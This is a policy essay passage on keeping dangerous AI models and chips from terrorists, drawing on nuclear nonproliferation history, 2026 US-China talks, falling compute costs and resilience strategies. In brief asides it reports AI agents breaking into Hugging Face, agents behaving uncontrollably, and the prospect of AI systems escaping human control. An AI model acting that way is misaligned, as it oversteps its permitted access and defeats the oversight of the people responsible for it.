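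The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. In 2005, states had agreed to extend an older convention, which protected nuclear material in international transit, to domestic material and facilities. The amendment needed 102 ratifications. More than 80 came after 2009, several of them in the weeks before the last summit, and the amendment took effect in May 2016. An approaching summit evidently pushed states to ratify, though not always quickly. The United States promised in 2010 to ratify and finished only in July 2015.

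### What the summits left out

The summits did not address military stocks, which held about 83 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. A European official told Davenport that the civilian removals were "just a drop in the bucket" by comparison. NTI complains in its *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* that leaders failed even to choose a forum for discussing the military material later.

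Voluntary pledges also favour easy tasks, because a government can promise what it already intended to do and count it as a success. China and India did not join a 2014 pledge to meet the intent of the IAEA's security guidelines until 2016. Their signatures suggest that repeated meetings can persuade reluctant governments, but the summits ended that year.

Russia, which had the largest stock of nuclear material, stayed away from the 2016 summit. The leaders then handed their work to the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships of states, and the officials who had prepared the summits formed a contact group. Those bodies still met, but presidents no longer had to arrive with a national commitment. Russia and the United States jointly led one of the partnerships, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which suspended its meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine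 in 2022.

### Pledges to guard weights

Sixteen AI developers already made one such pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. A company could keep that promise by buying a firewall. Pledges made at the Nuclear Security Summits were often easier to check. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had sent away the last of it by 2012.

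A useful AI pledge would name a standard and a date. A company might promise to reach SL4 within 18 months for any model that could help with mass killing, and its government might promise to send inspectors. Governments could also copy the IAEA's peer reviews, in which a country invites foreign experts to visit its nuclear sites and advise on protecting them. An Asian official told Davenport that people once took such visits as a sign that a country had a problem, and that the summits made them normal good practice. More than 20 countries, including China and the United States, asked for a visit during the summit years. AI developers that now keep their security levels private might accept a visit more readily if their competitors had just had one.

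AI developers could also learn from the conversion of research reactors, in which scientists kept their reactors but switched to fuel that nobody could use directly in a bomb. Many AI customers have no use for advanced virology, so a developer could supply them with a model trained without it. Only a few well-guarded sites would then need the full version.

Deleting surplus copies of weights would be much harder to confirm than removing uranium. Inspectors could watch a known quantity of uranium leave a country by ship and be sure that the country had that much less. A developer could delete a file in front of inspectors and still keep another copy. Deletion is still worthwhile when the developer is honest, because a thief could steal any forgotten copy, but it cannot reassure a government that distrusts the developer.

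The Nuclear Security Summits largely left out military stocks of nuclear material, and AI pledges limited to commercial models would repeat that omission. A company's most capable model may be unreleased, and armed forces may hold modified copies of other models. Thieves would have more reason to want these than the versions on sale.

### What would be on the list?

Resolution 1540, Nunn–Lugar and the Nuclear Security Summits could all rely on existing definitions of what was dangerous. The IAEA had already defined nuclear material and the quantities that mattered, and arms treaties specified which missiles they covered. Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" as those already covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or national control lists. A customs officer can therefore look up whether to stop a shipment.

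AI has no agreed international list of this kind. For chips, governments could begin with the American measure, total processing performance, and argue about the threshold. For model weights, they don't even have a national control to copy, because the United States dropped its own in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours concentrating on hardware. It compares published weights to encryption, which spreads instantly as a file, and argues that governments can verify controls only on physical equipment. A list of chips would be easier to enforce, but a threshold low enough to catch the 16 chips needed to run a stolen model would also cover many ordinary businesses.

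Another approach is to list models by the amount of computing used to train them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by this measure and track chips to verify the limit. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence while leaving current applications in use. A computing limit is simple, but it goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computing needed halved each year, a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁶ operations would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, well below a limit set at the original figure.

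Listing models by what they can do, as the red line on models with expert-level virology skills would, tracks the danger most closely, but governments would have to agree on the tests. Terrorists could also use a public list of models that failed to learn which ones to look for.

Governments could combine these methods. Any model above a modest computing threshold would go on the list automatically, and would come off if approved testers found that it gave little help with biological weapons. Testers would have to keep up with new releases. A distilled model might fall below the threshold, so officials would also need the power to add such a model by name. Developers would at least know before publishing a model whether they needed permission.

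Who writes the list may matter as much as its contents. Hatz warns that arrangements run by a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that don't. Many governments make the same complaint about nuclear controls. The United States and China could draft a list of chips and weights between themselves, much as the permanent members first drafted Resolution 1540, but the two countries would depend on other countries' customs officers to apply it.

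Some of those countries might apply it too eagerly. A duty to control chips would give a repressive government a pretext to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party. To prevent this, *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that several parties must approve any use of controls built into chips. It also recommends public logs, independent audits and powers that expire unless governments renew them. Each safeguard would make the controls slower to use in an emergency, but countries with reason to fear remote shutdown would be more likely to accept them.

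## Will rival powers cooperate to keep AI from third parties?

A list of dangerous chips and models would work only if both the United States and China took part. American companies design the best chips and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so either country could supply what the other was trying to withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the two to cooperate because doing so would protect each of them, just as the United States is safer when Russia knows where its own fissile material is.

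*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post discussing the paper, describes nonproliferation controls as incentive-compatible, meaning that each state serves its own interests by taking part. The post separates keeping computing power from terrorists and rogue states, which is the paper's concern, from keeping it from powerful states, which the post considers worthwhile to explore but sets aside. China has good reasons to keep chips from terrorists but no reason to help restrict its own supply.

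Self-interest is most likely to be enough when a country is tracking its own chips. China does not want anyone to use a stolen model against Shanghai, so it might keep a register of its chips without any agreement, and the United States would benefit without seeing it. Sharing the register is harder, because it would show a rival which data centres to sabotage. Pressing other countries to join takes money and uses up goodwill, so each power would prefer that the other do it.

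A country acting alone may do too little even within its own borders. Suppose that proper controls cost each country $2 billion a year, and that each country's controls prevent $1.5 billion of expected damage at home and another $1.5 billion in the other country. A country acting alone would lose $0.5 billion, so neither would start. If both acted, each would avoid $3 billion of damage and come out $1 billion ahead. But a country that spent nothing while the other kept its controls would come out $1.5 billion ahead. Both would therefore want an agreement but be tempted to cheat on it, so each would need a way to check on the other.

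### How the superpowers made the Nonproliferation Treaty

Rivals have agreed before to keep a weapon from others. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, with uniting the powers. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded during the Cold War, like members of a cartel, to force some states to comply. Coercing every state would have been too burdensome, so they also needed a grand bargain that most states would accept voluntarily.

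Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this collusion in how the treaty was negotiated and enforced. They also test their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Their theory implies that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. This is compatible with Asterisk's explanation that most states weighed the drawbacks and decided against the bomb, if superpower pressure was one of the drawbacks.

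Fear of terrorists plays little part in this history. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers had seen early proliferation disrupt their alliances. They point to France's policies on NATO and the split between China and the Soviet Union, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose comments the review discusses, gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to strategic parity, the rough equality of forces that left each superpower vulnerable to the other.

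Neither explanation applies easily to AI. No ally appears to have broken with Washington or Beijing because it acquired powerful AI, and China may gain influence when other countries adopt its free models. If the superpowers cooperated because they were at parity, American confidence in being ahead is an obstacle. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Supporters of MAIM could reply that both countries are vulnerable to sabotage whoever is ahead, but this encourages cooperation only if their leaders believe it.

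The historian Francis Gavin sees less cooperation in the nuclear precedent. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that stopping other countries from getting the bomb has been a lasting aim of American strategy, pursued through alliances, sanctions and threats as well as treaties. Nuti thinks Gavin slightly overstates the continuity. But if Gavin is broadly right, nonproliferation served American power as well as the common interest, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the same of controls on AI.

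The NPT also took twelve years, from 1958, when Ireland put forward the resolution that began the process at the United Nations, to 1970, when the treaty came into force. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations, disputes accounts that attribute the treaty to American and Soviet dominance and emphasises how much attention small powers also gave it. China did not join until 1992. In 1995, American diplomats secured the treaty's indefinite extension. *A subtle call to greatness* says the two superpowers could not have achieved this during the Cold War, even with their combined diplomatic power.

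Open-weight AI models trail closed ones by months, so a treaty that took twelve years would come long after the models it was meant to restrict had been released. Two governments could move faster on their own, but they would then have to persuade or coerce everyone else.

Cooperation between the great powers can also decay. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that such cooperation underpinned the nuclear regime and that growing rivalry is now eroding it. But at the September summit, the American and Chinese governments both called on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, so they can still agree on keeping a weapon from a weaker state.

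### What would other countries get?

According to *The Nuclear Club*, the NPT closed the official club of nuclear powers to new members as of 1 January 1967. In return, states without nuclear weapons kept the same right as every other state to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised powers promised to work towards reducing and ultimately eliminating their arsenals.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss sharing AI's benefits only in their conclusion, so their nonproliferation plan includes no comparable bargain. Access would be the easiest thing to offer. A government that registered its chips and prosecuted smugglers might get a reliable supply of new ones, cheap use of closed models for its hospitals and universities, and early warning of software flaws that threaten its power stations.

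Whether that is enough depends on what the government has to give up. Anyone can already download capable models for free. A ban limited to models with the skills of an expert virologist would leave most of these available, and a modest offer might be enough to win support for it. Broader restrictions would need a much better offer. Access to a closed model is also easier to lose than a downloaded copy, as foreign customers learned in June 2026 when the American government banned worldwide access to Mythos. A country asked to rely on American models would want some guarantee against another ban.

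The disarmament promise is harder to match. The closest equivalent would be a pledge by the United States and China not to seek sole control of superintelligence. MAIM tries to achieve that restraint by threat, and a country without an AI industry could not enforce the pledge. Such a country would also notice that the nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than half a century after promising to work towards eliminating them.

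Trump has shown little interest in a worldwide bargain. At the November 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Coe and Vaynman's theory applies to AI, a deal between the two powers alone would be hard to enforce, because few other countries would have a reason to comply voluntarily.

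### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Keeping AI from third parties was an early American aim in the talks with China. On 14 May 2026, the month of a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a protocol between the two countries would keep powerful models from non-state actors. The governments later agreed to something much less specific.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a formal way to communicate about AI risks. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) lists agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state actors among those risks. The summit produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for handling incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

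The White House did not explain how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would justify using it. It also did not say when the channel would start or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Whether the channel helps with nonproliferation will depend on these details. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick call might prevent retaliation. A warning about stolen weights or missing chips could also help catch the thief. But the government giving it would be admitting a security failure to its main rival, and perhaps telling that rival where to find the weights.

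The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the dialogue again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would be useful for a ban on publishing virologist models, since both governments would have to recognise such a model. But a week after the speech, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that the talks had produced few tangible results.

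Bessent was due to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government's account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

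The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Cyprus Mail, *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a wider agreement on guardrails, but it is unclear what this would require of either government.

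Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the new dialogue would meet by November. As of 21 November, neither government appears to have published the results of a formal round, and it is unclear whether the planned meeting between Bessent and He would have counted as one.

By then, the aim that Bessent announced in May had largely disappeared from the public results. Officials may still be pursuing it in private, and the broad phrase "safety risks" could cover terrorists. But the most specific commitment from Shenzhen is about how the two countries' militaries use AI, which has more to do with deterrence than nonproliferation.

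Bessent did talk about proliferation after the summit, but as a complaint about China. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, he said that foreign models, mostly Chinese, had spread around the world and that any AI-based attack seen today came from them. The claim about attacks is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic has reported that a criminal used Claude to steal data. Bessent's remedy was to keep American developers in the lead, which does not require China's help.

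### Containing China while asking for its help

The Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent had pressed for such action for months, but Trump's wish for good relations with Xi and other advisers' doubts had slowed it. Bessent was therefore trying to limit China's computing power while leading the AI talks with China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

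Yet by 11 May the same administration had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and a roughly comparable AMD chip, and the two companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

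Nvidia said it had shipped only limited numbers of the approved H200 chips and had since stopped, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few. But the H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100. If all the approved chips had reached their buyers, they would have provided more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

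A licensed chip sale is much better than a smuggled one for keeping AI from terrorists, because the seller knows who received the chips and an inspector can compare the number sold with the number on site. But a licensed sale may help China's AI industry or army just as much as a smuggled one. Someone who cares only about terrorism could therefore support selling Tencent 150,000 chips under strict accounting, while someone who wants to contain China would oppose the sale.

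The two aims conflict most over chips already smuggled into China. To keep them from North Korean buyers, Beijing would have to license the dealers who now sell them legally and register their stock. But an accurate register would show which Chinese companies had benefited from breaches of American law. As long as Washington might use the register to punish those companies, Beijing has a strong reason not to share it, and perhaps not to compile it at all.

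An amnesty might solve part of this problem. The United States could promise not to act against chips already in China if Beijing registered them and banned their resale to North Korea, Iran and buyers who hide their identity. American restrictions on new exports could continue. Members of Congress would probably object that this rewarded smuggling, and the Chinese government might see little reason to help while the export restrictions remained.

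Analysts disagree about how much Beijing wants to cooperate. The Brookings Institution sees common ground between the United States and China, but according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing fears falling behind more than misuse by non-state actors. China's complaints about chips fit the second view, though the American government seems to have similar priorities. In June, Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

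A government can fear its rival more than it fears terrorists and still want protection from both. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation with the United States against drugs and online fraud had produced good results. Such police work targets private criminals and does not require either country to fall behind the other. The same would be true of the most promising AI measures, such as exchanging the names of suspected chip buyers, prosecuting people who sell computing power to terrorists, and warning each other about groups trying to obtain dangerous models.

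## How long can denial last, and what should the time buy?

Even full cooperation between the United States and China would not keep advanced AI from terrorists forever. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and say it gives governments time to protect critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and otherwise limit the harm. They do not estimate how much time, and in their chapter on nonproliferation they cover these measures in one short paragraph after many pages on controls.

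### Why dangerous abilities get cheaper

Training a model to a given level of ability costs less each year. Developers find better algorithms and training data, chipmakers sell more computing power per dollar, and companies imitate one another through published research and distillation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

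If the computing needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until a smaller training run can match a larger one is

*t* = ln(*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂) ÷ ln *r*,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of operations in the larger and smaller runs. Suppose that a company trains a dangerous model with 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a group can afford 10²⁴. The first number is 460 times the second. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the group can match the model after about 5.6 years. If it falls sixfold a year, the wait is 3.4 years. On the earlier assumptions about H100s, and at $3 an hour for each chip, the original run would cost about $960 million and the later one about $2 million. The group would still need people who could train a model.

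Nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models, summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher range of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025.

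| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for a 460-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 6.2 years (3.3 to 10.5) |
| Epoch AI author's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 2.7 years (1.6 to 8.8) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 1.5 to 2.2 years |

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use. One common method is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less computing, and fit a line through them, sometimes using only three models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could turn a single fivefold saving within one month into a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. Inflated test scores can also make progress look faster than it is.

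The cause of the decline matters as well as its speed. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured improvement may come from larger training runs rather than a stream of new ideas. Epoch AI reports that one change in model design cut the computing needed about 6-fold in a tiny training run but 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. A small group would gain less from such changes than a big company, and costs might fall more slowly if companies stopped enlarging their runs. Imitating a larger model can help small developers much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computing. For dangerous subjects, safeguards on the larger model should slow such imitation.

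Running a model gets cheaper too. For open-weight models with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes a 3.2-fold yearly fall in price to better algorithms and another 1.3-fold to better hardware. At the combined rate of about 4.2-fold a year, a group that might now pay $35,000 a month to rent 16 chips could get the same ability for less than $500 a month three years later.

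None of these waits matters if somebody publishes comparable weights, because the group can then skip training. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months, while the wait in the sixfold example is 3.4 years. Chip controls might therefore delay a terrorist by years if developers withhold dangerous weights, but only by months if one developer publishes them. That makes an agreement on publishing weights more urgent than a tighter limit on chips.

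### The adaptation buffer

Falling costs also help the leading developers, who can use the savings to build better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the performance effect, and calls the spread of existing abilities to more people the access effect. The companies with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others will reach it later.

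In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases her alternative on this delay. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some groups will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she doesn't think strict, lasting control of access is the only answer.

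Her argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. A government can watch the most advanced AI project in the world by looking for the largest clusters of chips, because the leading project will always need a lot of them. But to stop novices from making smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of AI capability, which more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

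The American rule of November 2026 shows how quickly this could happen. Its limit on rented computing is equivalent to about 750 H100s. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, officials would have to lower the limit to 250 chips after one year and 28 after three to keep it equally strict. After four years the limit would be nine chips, about one server, and the rule would reach many small businesses. Toner thinks such a system would threaten people's freedom and still fail.

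Toner proposes instead to treat the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, the leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and everyone else can prepare. Governments could help power companies and hospitals rebuild their computer security, and plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines and drugs that work on many pathogens at once. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

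Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new abilities private for a while, which Toner supports even if people call it nonproliferation. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner argued that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with them.

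Toner supports some of the same controls for a different purpose. She thinks export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many developers can build the huge clusters needed to train the leading models. She is much less confident that society can adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience with that problem.

Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely, but they too describe nonproliferation as a way to buy time. The two sides still disagree about where most of the money and political effort should go, and about what governments should do when cheap models make the controls intrusive. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say when they would relax a control.

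### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer it to restricting AI, partly because restrictions tend to expand. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from everyone would have to restrict chips, open-weight models and paid access to closed models, and might end up deciding what research people could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions need strong justification because they act on harm that has not yet happened and burden companies that did not cause it, and because governments often impose them by emergency order.

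Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of computer security as evidence that society can adapt. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Both attackers and defenders used them, but defenders could usually examine their own systems more closely. Companies also paid people to report flaws and improved how they delivered updates. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were painful and that teenagers brought down major shopping sites.

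This is good evidence about browsers and operating systems, but weaker about power stations and pandemics, where fixes take much longer. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the steps between getting advice and releasing a pathogen. Governments can watch who buys the materials and equipment without restricting AI.

Bernardi and colleagues give the most systematic account of where to intervene. They describe a chain in which someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Nonproliferation acts on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the rest through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. They apply the scheme to attacks on infrastructure, but it also fits biological attacks.

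| Type of measure | What it does | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes a dangerous attempt harder or less attractive | International cooperation to prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Makes the attempt less likely to succeed | AI that finds and repairs flaws | Masks and cleaner indoor air |
| Remedy | Limits the damage afterwards | Backup power and repair drills | Rapid vaccine production |

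Small improvements at several stages can combine into a large one, so no single measure has to be excellent. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves their chance of success and remedy halves the damage from each success, the expected harm falls to an eighth. Most of these measures also help against accidents, ordinary criminals and natural diseases.

Society also has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring the results. The last step is often the slowest. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

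Kapoor and Narayanan convincingly explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals, utilities and local officials to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. But the same difficulty of coordination is a reason to doubt that governments will use an adaptation buffer well, since hundreds of organisations would have to act within a few months.

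### Some defences take longer than the buffer

The strongest objection to relying on adaptation is that some defences take much longer than a few months. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took longer to win approval than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones. So governments would have to build vaccine factories and fill warehouses before they knew which pathogen to expect. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short and that several new dangers could arrive at once. A new technique might also make models already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

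For biology, the case for withholding model weights is still good even if resilience is the better long-term policy. Suppose a country needs three years to prepare for an attack, but the ability to carry it out will spread in one, leaving the country exposed for two years. Delaying the spread by another year would halve that exposure if the country is preparing in the meantime, but would only postpone the danger if nobody is.

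Bernardi and colleagues say adaptation complements controls on AI, much as preparing for a warmer climate complements cutting carbon emissions. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for defensive AI, such as a program that spots strange behaviour inside a power station, in addition to export controls and safeguards. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends both defensive technology and a longer American lead over China, which would buy time to manage the risks.

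Denial and defense can still compete for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw resources away from repairing weak computer systems. One remedy is to tie each restriction to the work it is supposed to make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the same model may be too dangerous to publish in one society and acceptable in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb. A government could ban publication of models with virologist-level skills until, say, DNA synthesis companies screen all their orders and hospitals hold enough masks. Developers would know what had to change, and officials could not easily extend the ban out of habit.

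Denial might also last longer than Toner expects. Costs fall because researchers find improvements and others copy them, and the leading companies now publish less about their methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts estimates that computing requirements fall 3- to 60-fold a year, but concludes that governments should prepare to restrict development itself. Under his plan, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, cap the size of training runs, and limit research that makes the cap less effective. Relatively few people can advance the leading models, so governments might notice if these people joined a secret project.

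Barnett, who works at MIRI, mainly wants to preserve governments' ability to halt dangerous AI, and terrorism is only part of that concern. His most useful claim for nonproliferation is that governments could repair a refusal to allow inspections, but would find it almost impossible to reverse better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. This favours limiting publication early, even when the evidence is incomplete. But limits on research would be the kind of intrusive control that Toner warns about. They would also require the United States and China to trust each other far more than their 2026 talks suggest they do.

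### What the time has bought by late 2026

The clearest progress is in finding software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Claude Mythos, began with 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, according to Just Security. It includes nonprofits that protect open-source software. OpenAI runs a similar programme. The jump in Mozilla's security fixes in April 2026 is the best public measure of what such access can achieve.

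Mozilla may be unusual, however. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have made finding flaws much faster without speeding up repairs as much. A flaw that defenders know about but have not fixed is still open to attack. If a model finds 400 flaws a month and engineers can repair only 100, they will have 1,800 unrepaired after six months. More money for engineers would then do more good than a better model. Nobody appears to have published totals for how many of the flaws Glasswing found have working repairs, or how many hospitals and power companies have installed those repairs.

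The head start was also imperfect, because at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean the agencies no longer think they can reserve strong hacking abilities for well-meaning users.

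Another buffer period began in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking abilities could appear between January and April 2027. Astra may be harder to match than earlier models, but a water company that takes a year to replace its control software cannot count on a longer delay.

DNA screening has made less progress. The Biden administration created a screening framework for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA under its 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May told officials to revise or replace the framework. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening among the tasks for governments. Many companies screen voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't, just as they can look for an AI model with weaker safeguards. Nouri suggests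 building screening into the machines that make DNA, which would also cover laboratories that make their own.

Governments have both strengthened and weakened pandemic preparedness. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States announced that it was leaving the organisation. That August, the American health department said it was winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. mRNA technology had produced some of the fastest Covid-19 vaccines, so the cut weakened one of the few defences that might be ready within a year of an attack.

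*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests how governments could measure their progress. They could track how quickly organisations install security updates, how many specialists can respond to a chemical or biological attack, and how large medical stockpiles are. Governments already collect some of these figures for other purposes. If they published them every few months alongside estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, people could see whether defences were improving faster than dangerous abilities were spreading.
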